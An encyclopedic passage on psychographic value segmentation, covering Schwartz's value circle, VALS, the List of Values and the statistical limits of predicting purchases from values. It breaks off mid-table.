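# Psychographic value segmentation and the machine inference of human values

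## Values, market segments and tests of prediction

Psychographic segmentation is a market research method that groups people by their values, attitudes, interests and personality to predict what they will buy or which message will persuade them. The measurements themselves are called psychographics. Market researchers adopted the method in the 1960s, using long questionnaires. Later practitioners drew similar conclusions from purchase records, web browsing and Facebook Likes. AI developers now build systems that infer a person's values from conversation, sometimes to adapt an answer to that person and sometimes to represent people who are absent. All these methods use a limited record of a person to infer what matters to them or predict what they will do next.

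### Values and their neighbours

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach defined values in 1973 as "enduring beliefs" that one way of acting, or one state of life, is preferable to its opposite. *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, by Lee, Soutar and Louviere, starts from his wording. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, narrowed this definition in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994). He defined a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance from person to person, and serves as a guiding principle in life. This definition includes security and independence but excludes thirst and a preference for blue ties.

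When a man buys a bicycle to ride to work, the purchase is a single event. His preference is for this bicycle over the others in the shop at their prices. He probably also has an attitude, a favourable opinion of cycling. A value may also lie behind the purchase, such as care for nature, though it could as easily be independence or thrift. A personality trait, by contrast, describes how a person tends to think, feel and behave, whatever he considers important, so an untidy man can value order highly. Traits and values do overlap. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, report that people who value self-direction tend to score high on openness, one of the "Big Five" traits (the others are conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). When they reanalysed older data, they found that the wish to think for oneself accounted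 for the link, not the wish to act for oneself.

The bicycle also shows why it is hard to infer a value from an act. Almost any act serves some values and works against others. Schwartz (2023) gives the example of churchgoing in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter that dates back to the design of the European Social Survey in the early 2000s. Churchgoing may express tradition, conformity, security or concern for others, and it sacrifices some pleasure and novelty. Opinions are ambiguous too. A person who ranks free speech as the country's most important goal is probably tolerant, but might be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

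### The Rokeach and Schwartz questionnaires

In Rokeach's survey, also from 1973, respondents rank each of two lists of 18 values in order of importance. The "terminal" values are states of life worth reaching, such as family security, a world at peace and an exciting life. The "instrumental" values are ways of behaving, such as ambition, honesty and obedience. Rokeach gathered candidates from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, then cut them to 36 with as little overlap as he could manage. He had no theory from which to derive them. Schwartz objects that the lists leave out tradition and power, and that the items are too abstract for people with little schooling.

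Ranking also forces someone who cares equally about honesty and courage to put one first. Rating each value separately avoids this, but then people rate nearly everything as important. Lee and colleagues had 202 Western Australians rate Schwartz's ten values on a nine-point scale, and four of the values had the same average, 4.36. Another 404 people chose the most and least important values from each of several short lists, and the averages were much more spread out.

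Schwartz began with a theory of three requirements: people have bodily needs, they must coordinate with one another, and their groups must survive. He derived ten values from these requirements and arranged them in a circle. The table lists the values in their order around the circle.

| Value | Central goal | Shared with the value in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern for others above selfish interests |
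| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Behaviour that supports close relationships |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Putting social expectations before the self |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Keeping arrangements that give life certainty |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Control as a guard against uncertainty |
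| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Social superiority and esteem |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Satisfaction centred on the self |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Pleasant excitement |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Interest in novelty and mastery |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Trust in one's own judgement (with universalism, in the first row) |

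Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. A promotion at work brings success and usually some authority, so a person who pursues achievement can easily pursue power as well. Opposite values conflict because an action that serves one tends to hinder the other. Time spent working towards a promotion, for example, can't be spent helping a friend. Schwartz groups these oppositions into two dimensions. Self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposed to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposed to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

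The evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling, a technique that maps values close together when people's ratings of them rise and fall together. Schwartz reports broadly the same map in samples from 67 countries, although most of the samples were schoolteachers or students. The circle can also be used to predict behaviour. If one value goes with a behaviour, neighbouring values should go with that behaviour a little less, and opposing values should go against it. Among 3,210 South Africans, alcohol use had a correlation of 0.12 with hedonism, 0.09 with stimulation and −0.18 with tradition. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.) Schwartz predicted this order, but the correlations are small, and he acknowledges that other things matter more to how much people drink.

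Schwartz's later instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, never mentions values. It consists of short descriptions of people, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." Respondents mark how much each person is like them, in one of six boxes from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz simplified the language until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. For the European Social Survey, he proposed a version with 21 portraits that takes five or six minutes.

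The scores still need a correction, because some people rate everything highly. Suppose two people both score 5 on security, but one averages 5 over all the portraits and the other averages 3. Only the second gives security any priority. Researchers therefore subtract each person's own average, or control for it statistically. Lee and colleagues correlated raw ratings of the ten values with 20 everyday behaviours, each chosen to express one of the values. Of the 200 correlations, 55 were statistically significant even though the behaviour expressed neither the value in question nor one of its neighbours. Controlling for personal averages reduced these to seven.

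In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries, with three portraits for each value. They split security, for instance, into personal security and societal security. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security tended to expect harm from immigration, while valuing personal security did not predict that view.

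### How researchers make a segment

Marketers in the early 1960s knew their customers' age, sex and income. In 1964 the researcher Daniel Yankelovich argued that they needed to know more than this. At about the same time another market researcher, Emanuel Demby, began to use the word "psychographics" for differences among people within one demographic group. For example, two forty-year-old accountants on the same salary might spend a bonus differently, one on a sailing trip and the other on a burglar alarm.

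To make segments, an analyst first writes a set of statements ("I like to try new things") and asks a sample of people to mark their agreement from 1 to 5. Factor analysis then combines statements with correlated answers into a few scores, so that each respondent becomes a point in a space with one axis per score. The analyst then clusters these points. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the computer picks k starting centres. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. The analyst looks at the typical answers in each group and invents a label, such as "Cautious Providers". New customers can then be placed using only the few questions that best distinguish the groups. VALS, the typology that made the method famous, put American adults into nine such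 groups.

Two of these steps, the grouping and the labelling, deserve suspicion. The software produces five groups whenever the analyst asks for five, whether or not people fall into five kinds. The label then suggests a type of person, although two people on either side of a border may have more in common than two members of the same group. Schwartz has long treated the borders between his values as a convenience, like the borders between colours, and the borders between segments of people need at least as much caution.

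### Reliability

A segment is useful only if the measurement behind it would come out much the same a second time. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, treat every observed score as the sum of a true score and random error. The true score is just the average a person would get over endless repetitions, so a biased questionnaire has a biased true score. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from true scores:

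reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. It can be estimated by giving the same people the same test twice and correlating the results. For the Portrait Values Questionnaire, Schwartz reports figures between 0.66 and 0.88 for Israeli students after two weeks, and between 0.62 and 0.82 for German students after six. It can also be estimated by checking how well the items for one value agree with each other. Those figures are lower, ranging from 0.37 for tradition to 0.79 for hedonism, partly because Schwartz used only a few items for each value and varied them to cover its whole meaning.

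An unreliable score exaggerates how unusual people are. If the reliability is 0.64 and a customer scores 10 points above average, the best estimate of the true score is only 6.4 points above average. If a marketer selects the top tenth of customers by score and measures them again, their average score will be closer to that of the whole list.

Error also shrinks correlations. Revelle and Condon give a formula for recovering the true correlation from the observed one; turned round, it is

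observed r = true r × √(reliability of predictor × reliability of outcome)

Suppose that a value and a buying habit have a true correlation of 0.5, that the questionnaire measures the value with a reliability of 0.64, and that one week's purchases measure the habit with a reliability of only 0.25. The researcher will observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.2. The square of a correlation, R², is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictor accounts for, and here it falls from 25% to 4%. A longer record of purchases would raise the observed correlation even with the same questionnaire. If four weeks are equally noisy and their errors are independent, their total has a reliability of about 0.57 and the observed correlation rises to about 0.3.

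Marketing scholars argued over this in the 1970s. Morrison (1973), in *Evaluating Market Segmentation Studies*, noted that segmentation studies often had an R² of 0.01 or 0.02 and that by this standard virtually all of them had failed. He thought the standard was wrong because a model may predict a household's average purchases well and its purchases in one particular period badly, a point restated in *Note—On Evaluating Market Segmentation Studies and the Properties of R2*. *Criteria for Market Segmentation Studies*, a reply to Morrison, puts the R² of a correctly specified study at roughly 0.5 or more, which would mean that many of the earlier models were poor. Both explanations are consistent with the formula, since a low correlation can come from a noisy outcome or from a value that has little to do with the purchase. To find out which, a researcher has to estimate how reliable the outcome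 is.

### Predictive and incremental validity

Predictive validity is the degree to which a measurement predicts behaviour that was not used to construct it. Analysts can easily break this condition. For example, if they cluster people partly by the cars they drive, finding that one cluster drives more sports cars does not test whether the clusters predict behaviour.

Incremental validity is a harder test, and a more useful one for a buyer of research. It is the accuracy that measuring values adds to a prediction already based on age, income and other easily obtained facts. Values vary with age. In an Italian sample of 5,867 people, Schwartz found a correlation of −0.35 between age and hedonism. If age had a correlation of −0.30 with buying concert tickets and hedonism had no influence of its own, hedonism would still have a correlation of about 0.1 with ticket buying (−0.35 × −0.30). A marketer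 who already knew the customers' ages would gain no accuracy by measuring their hedonism.

Whether demographics or psychographics better predict consumer choices depends on the product. *Predicting Consumer Behavior and Media Preferences* covers more than 45,000 people and their purchases, from mobile phones to lottery tickets. Each type of data explained surprisingly little, but demographics did better for electronics and psychographics did better for television programmes.

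### Groups and individuals

The base rate is the share of the whole population that buys the product or has the trait. Lift is the share within a selected group divided by the base rate, so a lift of 1 means the selection did no better than picking names at random.

Suppose a questionnaire divides people into two equal groups, half of all people buy the product, and group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with buying. With these even splits, the correlation equals the difference between the two groups' buying rates, so 60% buy in one group and 40% in the other. An advertiser who sends 1,000 letters to the first group reaches 600 buyers instead of the 500 a random list would give, a lift of 1.2. But predicting that everyone in the first group will buy and no one in the second will is wrong for 40% of people, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

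Most products have far lower base rates, which widens the gap between the two uses. Suppose 2% of people buy, 3% in one group and 1% in the other. The correlation is then only about 0.07, but the lift in the better group is 1.5. If a letter costs 50 cents and a sale earns $20, a random mailing loses 10 cents a letter, while a mailing to the better group makes 10 cents a letter. The best guess about any one member of that group is still that they won't buy, since 97 in 100 don't.

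## VALS and the List of Values

SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, turned psychographics into a branded product in 1978 with VALS, short for Values and Lifestyles. Its creator, Arnold Mitchell, was a futurist who studied consumers. According to *The Framework*, a history and description of VALS from the company that later owned it, Mitchell set out to explain why American society fragmented in the 1960s, and his first model dealt with attitudes towards society and its institutions. Marketers who saw the model encouraged him to extend it into a marketing tool. His 1983 book about it, *The Nine American Lifestyles*, became a bestseller.

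### Mitchell's nine types

Mitchell arranged his types in a hierarchy, an idea he took from the psychologist Abraham Maslow. Maslow held that people turn to higher needs once they have largely met the lower ones. Food and safety come first, then belonging, then esteem, and finally the full use of one's abilities. The lowest VALS types are preoccupied with survival and safety. Above them are the Belongers, followed by two types who want status.

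The other influence was the sociologist David Riesman, who had contrasted inner-directed people, who follow goals instilled in childhood, with people who take their cues from their contemporaries. Riesman thought the first type was giving way to the second. Mitchell kept the contrast but made inner direction the more advanced stage, which a person normally reaches only after some years of living by other people's opinions.

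In 1980 SRI surveyed 1,635 Americans and their partners. Mitchell used the answers to choose the attitude and demographic questions that best sorted adults into the nine types, and to weight each question. Each answer raises or lowers the respondent's score for each type by a set amount, and the respondent is assigned to the type with the highest total. The table shows each type's share in that survey beside the share SRI International reported for 1981.

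| Group | Type | Typical member | 1980 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need-driven | Survivors | Very poor, often old, with little hope | 4% | 4% |
| Need-driven | Sustainers | Close to poverty, angry, determined to get ahead | 7% | 7% |
| Outer-directed | Belongers | Conventional, attached to family and church | 35% | 39% |
| Outer-directed | Emulators | Ambitious, imitating the Achievers | 9% | 8% |
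| Outer-directed | Achievers | Affluent, often a leader in business or government | 22% | 20% |
| Inner-directed | I-Am-Mes | Young, impulsive, fiercely individualistic | 5% | 3% |
| Inner-directed | Experientials | Looking for direct and intense experience | 7% | 6% |
| Inner-directed | Societally Conscious | Active in causes such as conservation | 9% | 11% |
| Both | Integrateds | Psychologically mature, able to lead or to follow | 2% | 2% |

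SRI meant the order as a ranking of psychological maturity. It placed Emulators above Belongers because Emulators asked more of themselves, although it thought many Emulators had unrealistic goals and most Belongers were content. People could move up, usually by a level or two in a lifetime.

In VALS, people who moved to a higher stage also kept the values of the stages they had left. SRI compared a person to an onion, with older layers of values inside newer ones, and reported that highly developed people often identify with many of the types or even all nine. This makes the highest type, the Integrated, hard to measure, because a respondent who agrees with everything out of habit gives much the same answers. The usual remedy, subtracting each person's average rating, would correct for the habit but also remove the breadth that Mitchell took as a sign of maturity.

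Customers' types also revealed a good deal about their age and income. Survivors were poor and old almost by definition, and Achievers were affluent. The median age was 26 for Experientials and 38 for the Societally Conscious. Any claim about how well the types predict purchases therefore needs to take age and income into account.

The shares in the table changed noticeably between the two surveys, in April 1980 and October 1981. SRI considered the later survey a confirmation of its November 1980 report on what happens to lifestyles in hard times. Belongers increased, as people sought safety in tradition, and so did the Societally Conscious, who were already used to frugal living. Showier types such as the Emulators and I-Am-Mes declined. With two random samples of 1,635, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to about three points in a group as large as the Belongers, so their four-point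 rise is probably real. The one-point fall in Emulators could easily be chance. SRI was surprised that the need-driven types had not grown, although far more Sustainers reported being out of work.

If the Belongers did grow by four points in 18 months, VALS was partly measuring the economic mood. A company that planned a product around the size of one type could find that the size had changed by the time the product was ready to sell.

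### What advertisers bought

VALS clients received descriptions of the types and a way to find out which types their own customers belonged to. *Applications* (2002), from SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, the SRI spin-off that had by then taken over the system, lists several uses. Clients could estimate the size of the market for a new product, recruit focus groups of people with similar motivations, and choose the language, images and media for a campaign. They could also add the VALS questions to their own surveys to link them with other surveys that used the same questions.

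Suppose a car maker has surveyed its buyers and a magazine has surveyed its readers. Few people took part in both surveys, but both classify people by VALS type. If Achievers are 20% of adults and 40% of the car's buyers, they buy the car at twice the average rate, and everyone else buys it at three quarters of the average rate. If half the magazine's readers are Achievers, the expected lift from advertising there is (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 0.75), or about 1.4. This is lower than the lift of 2 for Achievers alone because the other half of the readers are less likely to buy the car. The calculation assumes that Achievers who read the magazine are as likely to buy the car as Achievers who don't, which can't be tested with either survey.

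Advertising agencies took up VALS quickly. SRI International's *VALS™ market research* links this to changes in advertising that began in the 1960s, when the industry was moving towards integrated marketing, and says that VALS let marketers think about consumers "beyond demographics". A portrait of a customer who wants to fit in, goes to church and distrusts novelty suggests a setting, a tone of voice and perhaps a plot to a copywriter, who can do little with knowing that the customer is 45 and earns an average salary. Such a portrait can help even if it fits individual customers badly. This may be why psychographics stayed popular with agencies even though Yankelovich, who had argued in 1964 for looking past demographics, later called it very weak at predicting purchases. The trade magazine *Advertising Age* named VALS one of the ten top market research breakthroughs of the 1980s, which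 is much better evidence of its popularity than of its accuracy.

### The List of Values

The main academic rival was much simpler. Lynn Kahle, a social psychologist who taught marketing at the University of Oregon, published the List of Values in 1983, having cut down and adapted earlier work by Maslow, Rokeach and others. It has nine items:

- self-respect
- security
- warm relationships with others
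- self-fulfilment
- a sense of accomplishment
- being respected
- a sense of belonging
- fun and enjoyment
- excitement

Respondents either rate how important each of the nine values is in their daily lives or rank all nine. Researchers group respondents into segments by their top value, such as security, and then compare what people in each segment buy, watch or believe. *Using the List of Values (LOV) to Understand Consumers* (Kahle and Kennedy, 1988) presented the method to marketers, along with ways to analyse the data.

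Several of the nine items resemble values on Schwartz's circle, such as security, achievement, hedonism and stimulation, but none covers tradition or concern for strangers and nature. A member of the Societally Conscious could express a commitment to conservation only through an item like self-fulfilment. The list also omits possessions. Corfman, Lehmann and Narayanan (1991), in *Values, Utility, and Ownership*, studied which optional durable goods 735 adults owned and found that adding a measure of materialism improved the list's predictions of value-related behaviour.

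Using only the top value also discards most of what the respondent said. A woman who rates security at 9 and warm relationships at 8 joins the same segment as a man who rates security at 9 and everything else at 3. If she reverses her two ratings a week later, she switches segments, although her values have hardly changed. The problem is worse with ratings than with rankings, because ratings often produce ties.

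Each value is also measured by a single item, so nothing offsets a careless answer. *Measuring Social Values* (1994) describes a version with several items per value. Adding items can make the measure much more reliable. If one item has a reliability of 0.4, three equally good items with independent errors have a combined reliability of about 0.67. However, more items make the questionnaire longer, and shortness was one of the list's attractions.

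More items might also clarify what respondents mean. Rokeach's survey gives a short gloss with each value, while Kahle's list gives only the label. Thompson (2009), in *Interpreting Kahle's List of Values*, asked 14 students at a university in the American Midwest to write their own definitions over ten days. Three women described being respected as fair treatment owed to everybody. Most of the other students thought people had to earn it, and some of the men had in mind the respect given to status or accomplishment, with examples ranging from teachers to mafia leaders and school bullies. Security meant a locked door to some students, and an emergency fund or friends to count on to others. One person in the security segment might therefore want a burglar alarm and another a savings account. Fourteen students can't show how common each reading is among consumers, and some wrote only a word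 or two, but the study shows that people can read the same label quite differently.

The List of Values shares a weakness with the more elaborate Rokeach survey from which it was derived. Beatty, Kahle and colleagues (1985), in *Alternative measurement approaches to consumer values*, compared the two and found that both involve some social desirability, meaning that people partly give the answers that make them look good. For example, it is easier to rank self-respect first than excitement.

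### VALS against the List of Values

*Alternative Measurement Approaches to Consumer Values* (Kahle, Beatty and Homer, 1986) compared the List of Values directly with VALS. Because Kahle had created the List of Values, a repeat by other researchers was especially welcome. *On Comparing Alternative Segmentation Schemes* (Novak and MacEvoy, 1990) repeated part of the comparison and then examined the role of standard demographic variables in both systems.

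Whether VALS or the List of Values predicts behavior better can depend on whether the user already has demographic data. VALS used demographic questions to assign people to types, while the List of Values asks only about values. Suppose, with invented figures, that VALS accounts for 6% of the variation in restaurant spending and the List of Values for 3%. Suppose also that age, income and education account for 5% on their own, and that adding VALS raises this to 6% while adding the List of Values raises it to 7%. A restaurant chain that already has this demographic data would get better predictions by adding the List of Values. A chain that knows nothing about its customers might still prefer VALS, since it combines demographics and attitudes.

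The form of the data also affects comparisons between the two systems. A researcher can enter the List of Values as nine separate ratings or as one segment based on the top value, and the nine ratings hold far more information. Comparing all nine ratings with a single VALS type therefore favours the list. Using only the top value reflects more closely how marketers used the two systems, but it discards much of what the list measures.

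A typology can predict purchases tolerably well even if its types are not distinct kinds of people. Lastovicka, Murry and Joachimsthaler (1990), in *Evaluating The Measurement Validity Of Lifestyle Typologies*, tested whether different methods could find the same VALS types in the same people. They measured the type of each of 100 men aged 18 to 24 in three ways. One was a statistical model of his answers to structured questions. The other two were coders' judgements, based on home interviews with open-ended questions and projective tasks. Projective tasks ask people to respond to something ambiguous, which may reveal attitudes they would not state directly.

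In a sound typology, a man who looks like an Emulator on the questionnaire should also look like one in the interview (convergent validity). His Emulator score from the questionnaire should also match his Emulator score from the interview more closely than it matches, say, his Achiever score (discriminant validity). Without discriminant validity, a high score on one type could just as well indicate another. VALS showed some convergent validity and very little discriminant validity. A second typology, which Lastovicka had developed with colleagues to study drinking and driving, did better on both.

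This is poor evidence for nine distinct types, but the sample put VALS at a disadvantage. Few men under 25 are likely to be Survivors or established Achievers, so the coders had to separate young men who differed less than the adult population does. Distinguishing people is also easier with a typology made for one specific behaviour than with one meant to cover the whole of adult life. The study does not show how VALS would have performed with a sample that included pensioners and company directors. The result still gives advertisers reason to be cautious about using VALS to distinguish kinds of young men.

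### From values to personality

SRI had already replaced the system by the time the two 1990 studies appeared. Mitchell died in July 1985, and between 1986 and 1989 a team from SRI, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley built a new VALS. According to *The Framework*, SRI replaced the original because it was losing its ability to predict consumer behavior as attitudes changed. The team concluded that personality is more stable over time than shared values and beliefs, and that individual differences affect purchases more directly than social trends do.

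A scoring key can become less accurate as attitudes change, even if people keep the same positions relative to one another. Suppose 60% of the Societally Conscious and 20% of Belongers agreed in 1980 that the government should do more to clean up rivers. Agreement was three times as common in the first group, so it was a strong clue to a person's type. If those figures had risen to 90% and 70% by 1988, agreement would be only about 1.3 times as common among the Societally Conscious, but a key with the 1980 weights would still count it as a strong clue. The key would misclassify many Belongers as Societally Conscious, and the two types would begin to look alike in the purchases that used to distinguish them.

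SRI's explanation is plausible, but *The Framework* gives no figures for the decline, which could also have had another cause. Mitchell's team chose and weighted its questions to fit the answers of one sample. Some patterns in any sample are accidental, and a key fitted to them will do worse with new people even if nobody's attitudes have changed. To separate the two causes, SRI would have had to test the original key on new samples from the start and publish the results. If the key did badly with new people in 1981, the fault lay mostly in how SRI had built it. If it did well in 1981 but badly in 1988, drift is the better explanation.

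SRI changed what the questionnaire measured instead of updating the weights with each new survey. The new system has two dimensions, primary motivation and resources. People motivated by ideals choose by standards such as quality, integrity and tradition; those motivated by achievement look for approval from a group that matters to them; and those motivated by self-expression want activity, excitement and freedom from social control. The resources dimension combines key demographics with traits such as energy, self-confidence, novelty seeking and vanity.

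| Type | Primary motivation | Resources | What they tend to buy, according to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | All three, to varying degrees | Highest | Upscale and niche products |
| Thinkers | Ideals | High | Durable, functional products |
| Believers | Ideals | Low | Familiar products and established brands |
| Achievers | Achievement | High | Premium products that show success |
| Strivers | Achievement | Low | Stylish copies of what richer people buy |
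| Experiencers | Self-expression | High | Fashion, socialising and entertainment |
| Makers | Self-expression | Low | Basic products, chosen for value |
| Survivors | None apparent | Lowest | Discounted goods from familiar brands |

*Bringing Futures into Focus* (2002), a sales brochure from SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, states that VALS now defines its segments by the personality traits that affect behaviour in the marketplace. Some traces of values remain. Achievement is one of Schwartz's ten values, and the description of ideals includes tradition and moral conviction. But novelty seeking, impulsiveness and vanity are traits, not values. SRI nonetheless kept "values" in the system's name. It sold the new version as VALS 2 for a time, then went back to VALS in 1991 to benefit from the brand's reputation.

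The change also broke continuity with the earlier version of VALS. The new list kept the names Achievers and Survivors but defined them differently, so researchers cannot trace either group through the 1980s by its label. In the early 1980s, SRI had made a long-range forecast, which it admitted was speculative, that the children of Experientials and the Societally Conscious would rebel by becoming a new kind of Achiever and would be the country's most important source of leaders by 2000. By that year, VALS no longer included Experientials, the Societally Conscious or Achievers in the original sense.

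Stability helps a company that wants to follow the same segments for years, but it does not make a trait useful for prediction. Adult height is more stable than either values or personality, yet it predicts few purchases other than clothes. The resources dimension again raises the question of whether psychographics add anything to demographics. Unsurprisingly, people with the most resources buy upscale products and people with the fewest buy discounted ones, so the test is whether vanity or novelty seeking improves a prediction that already includes income.

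### Secret scoring

Outsiders have found that test hard to run because the owner treats its methods of measurement as proprietary. Anyone can read the descriptions of the types, but only the company knows exactly how it uses people's answers to classify them as Achievers or Makers. Marketing scholars have objected that they often lack the information to judge whether the dimensions underlying commercial systems like this one are statistically sound. Some are also suspicious when a system reduces several hundred variables to two dimensions. They argue that if two dimensions really capture most of the differences between people, a much shorter and cheaper questionnaire should capture them too.

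Despite the secrecy, a client can still test VALS by having its customers classified and seeing what each type buys. But without the key, the client can't check how much of a successful prediction comes from income or education, which may already be in its own files. And if the share of Strivers rises from one survey to the next, the client can't tell whether the population has changed or the company has adjusted its weights. The List of Values has its faults, but it is open to anyone, and Thompson was able to examine it as an undergraduate.

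The company does have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a competitor with the key could sell the same classification without paying for the research. Its case for the system does not depend on publishing the key. It argues that a ready-made typology saves clients the time they would spend building their own, and that VALS protects them from false conclusions based on one product category because it covers a wide range of products and media. It also argues that because personality is stable, what a client learns this year should still hold in later years. The company cites the system's stability 15 years after its development as support for the theory behind it, but a company can keep the same eight types for as long as it likes. To support the theory, the same people would have to stay in the same types, and the types would have to keep predicting purchases.

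The brochure also reports client results. A cruise line that used VALS to design its mailings and choose ZIP codes increased reservations by 400%. A Japanese car maker repositioned its products for the American market, and the resulting campaign raised sales by 60% in six months. An electric utility reported a 25% increase in participation in an energy-saving programme. Some clients therefore did well after using VALS, but the brochure doesn't compare their results with what they would have achieved without it. The cruise line, for instance, sent new material to selected neighbourhoods, which differ in income and age as well as in personality. To isolate the effect of VALS, it could have sent the same letters to a second set of ZIP codes chosen only by income and age. A sales brochure is also likely to leave out clients whose sales stayed flat.

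SRI's spin-off Strategic Business Insights still sells VALS, and SRI International says that leading advertising agencies and consumer product makers around the world use it. The eight types in the table cover only English-speaking adults in the United States, and critics have long considered the framework too tied to American culture for international use.

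## How well general values and lifestyles predict purchases

For years before VALS came out in 1978, marketing researchers had been testing whether general descriptions of people predict particular purchases. William Wells, who worked at an advertising agency, reviewed their results in *Psychographics* (1975). His review covers five case histories of psychographic research in use and the objections to it.

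### Wells's correlations

Wells reported that correlations between a psychological measure and what individuals bought usually fell between −0.20 and 0.20. Measures related to the product predicted purchases better, and combinations of several such measures predicted them better still.

| Predictor | Typical correlation with individual behaviour | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| One general measure | −0.20 to 0.20 | 4% or less |
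| One measure relevant to the product | 0.20s and 0.30s | 4% to 15% |
| Several relevant measures combined | 0.50s and 0.60s | 25% to 48% |

Relevance probably matters because a general value tends to affect a purchase through something more specific. Suppose valuing security has a correlation of 0.4 with worrying about burglary, which has a correlation of 0.35 with buying an alarm. If security affects alarm buying in no other way, it correlates with alarm buying at only 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14. An alarm company could predict purchases better by asking about worry over burglary. The study of durable goods by Corfman and colleagues fits this pattern, since the List of Values predicted better once they added materialism, which is much more closely related to what people own.

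The figures in the last row are multiple correlations. A multiple correlation is the correlation between purchases and a weighted sum of several measures, with the weights chosen to fit the purchases as closely as possible. Five measures that each have a correlation of 0.25 with buying, and none with each other, give a multiple correlation of 0.56. If the five have correlations of 0.3 with each other, the figure drops to 0.38. Measures this weak can reach a multiple correlation in the 0.50s only if together they cover several different reasons for buying.

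### Prediction after the fact

Wells objected that "prediction" in this literature often meant a correlation between answers that people gave on the same day. A man who bought a tent last month has a reason to agree that he likes camping, whatever he thought before. A questionnaire given before the purchase might not have identified him as a likely buyer. To test prediction in the ordinary sense, a researcher would have to ask people about camping in January and then record who buys a tent by December.

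Multiple correlations also need to be checked on new people, for the same reason as Mitchell's scoring key. If a researcher uses 30 statements unrelated to buying to predict the purchases of 200 respondents, the statements will still account for about 15% of the variation on average, a multiple correlation of about 0.39. The same weights would give a correlation of about zero with new people.

Segments can be just as accidental, and Wells warned that clusters from one sample could vanish in the next. Suppose an analyst splits 1,000 respondents at random into two halves and finds five clusters in each. The clusters should match if people fall into five distinct groups. But if people are spread evenly, with no gaps between groups, the borders between clusters will depend on chance differences between the halves, and people who resemble the "Cautious Providers" of one half may be scattered over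 three clusters in the other. The analyst can check by assigning everyone in the second half to the nearest cluster from the first, then counting how often this agrees with the second half's own clusters.

*Assessing the Reliability of Psychographic Analyses* (1983) mentions clients' doubts about whether the segments were real. Researchers tended to write new lifestyle statements for each project, often with little theory behind them, so they had few earlier results to compare with. The paper proposes a check called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the analyst repeats the analysis once for each respondent, leaving out only that respondent each time. If the results hardly change, they don't depend on a few unusual people. The method works with small samples, which makes it practical for a single client's survey, but it can't show that people in another city, or the same people two years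 later, would give similar answers.

Even segments with clearly different lifestyles may buy much the same things. In a dissertation, Heisenberger clustered people by their answers to lifestyle questions. The segments differed a good deal in lifestyle, as expected given how he formed them. They were demographically very similar, so age and income would not have distinguished them. But when he compared their product use exhaustively, he found few significant differences, and the segments did not judge products consistently from one category to another.

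Wells also pointed out that a valid measure can be useless. Agreement with "I like hunting" predicts buying shotgun shells, but it nearly restates the behaviour, and an ammunition company already knows that its customers hunt. This complicates the table above, because questions predict better as they get closer to the purchase, but marketers learn less from them. A marketer needs a question that predicts the purchase and also reveals something new, such as which hunters would pay more for shells that pollute less.

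### Differences between groups

Critics took the low figures for individuals as proof that segmentation had failed. In 1968 the marketing scholars Frank Bass, Douglas Tigert and Ronald Lonsdale replied that marketers were looking for differences between groups, and that these could be large even where nobody could predict what an individual would buy.

A lifestyle score that is only weakly correlated with purchases can still distinguish groups that buy more from groups that buy less. Suppose households buy an average of ten packs of a product a year, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of ten packs, and the score has a correlation of 0.2 with the number they buy. The score accounts for only 4% of the variation in purchases. Yet if the scores follow a bell curve and an analyst sorts households into fifths by score, the top fifth will average about 12.8 packs and the bottom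 fifth about 7.2. The top group buys nearly 80% more, a large enough difference to help a company decide where to advertise.

Group averages can also make a weak measure look strong. In the same example, the averages of the five groups fall almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against their average scores. A consultant who showed a client only that chart would describe the groups accurately but hide how much households within each group differ.

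There is also some variation between individuals that no measure can predict. *Evaluating Market Segmentation Studies* showed that even a good model can have an R² of zero, for example if every household buys soap at the same average rate but in different weeks. *Criteria for Market Segmentation Studies* offers a way to estimate from short records how well a prediction matches long-run behaviour. A simple version needs only two weeks of purchases. If a score has a correlation of 0.2 with each week's purchases, and the two weeks have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, the estimated correlation between the score and the household's long-run average is 0.2 ÷ √0.25, or 0.4. Even this higher correlation leaves 84% of the variation in long-run buying unexplained.

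The reply by Bass and his colleagues therefore shows that many weak correlations can still be useful to a seller who targets groups and can reach them. It doesn't show that psychological measures find better groups than age and income do, or that a group's members prefer one company's brand to another's.

### Product categories and brands

In 1959, before Wells's review, F. B. Evans published what Kostadinova calls a controversial article on whether psychological or objective facts about people predicted the choice between a Ford and a Chevrolet. Many later researchers looked for similar links. Fennell, Allenby and colleagues (2003), in *The Effectiveness of Demographic and Psychographic Variables*, examined a large set of the demographic and general psychographic descriptions that marketers commonly use. These descriptions predicted whether people used a type of product, but they didn't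 predict which brand people preferred, because each description had the same relation to every brand.

Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that a survey covers 1,000 sociable people and 1,000 reserved people, and each coffee drinker uses one of three brands.

| | Sociable people | Reserved people |
|---|---|---|
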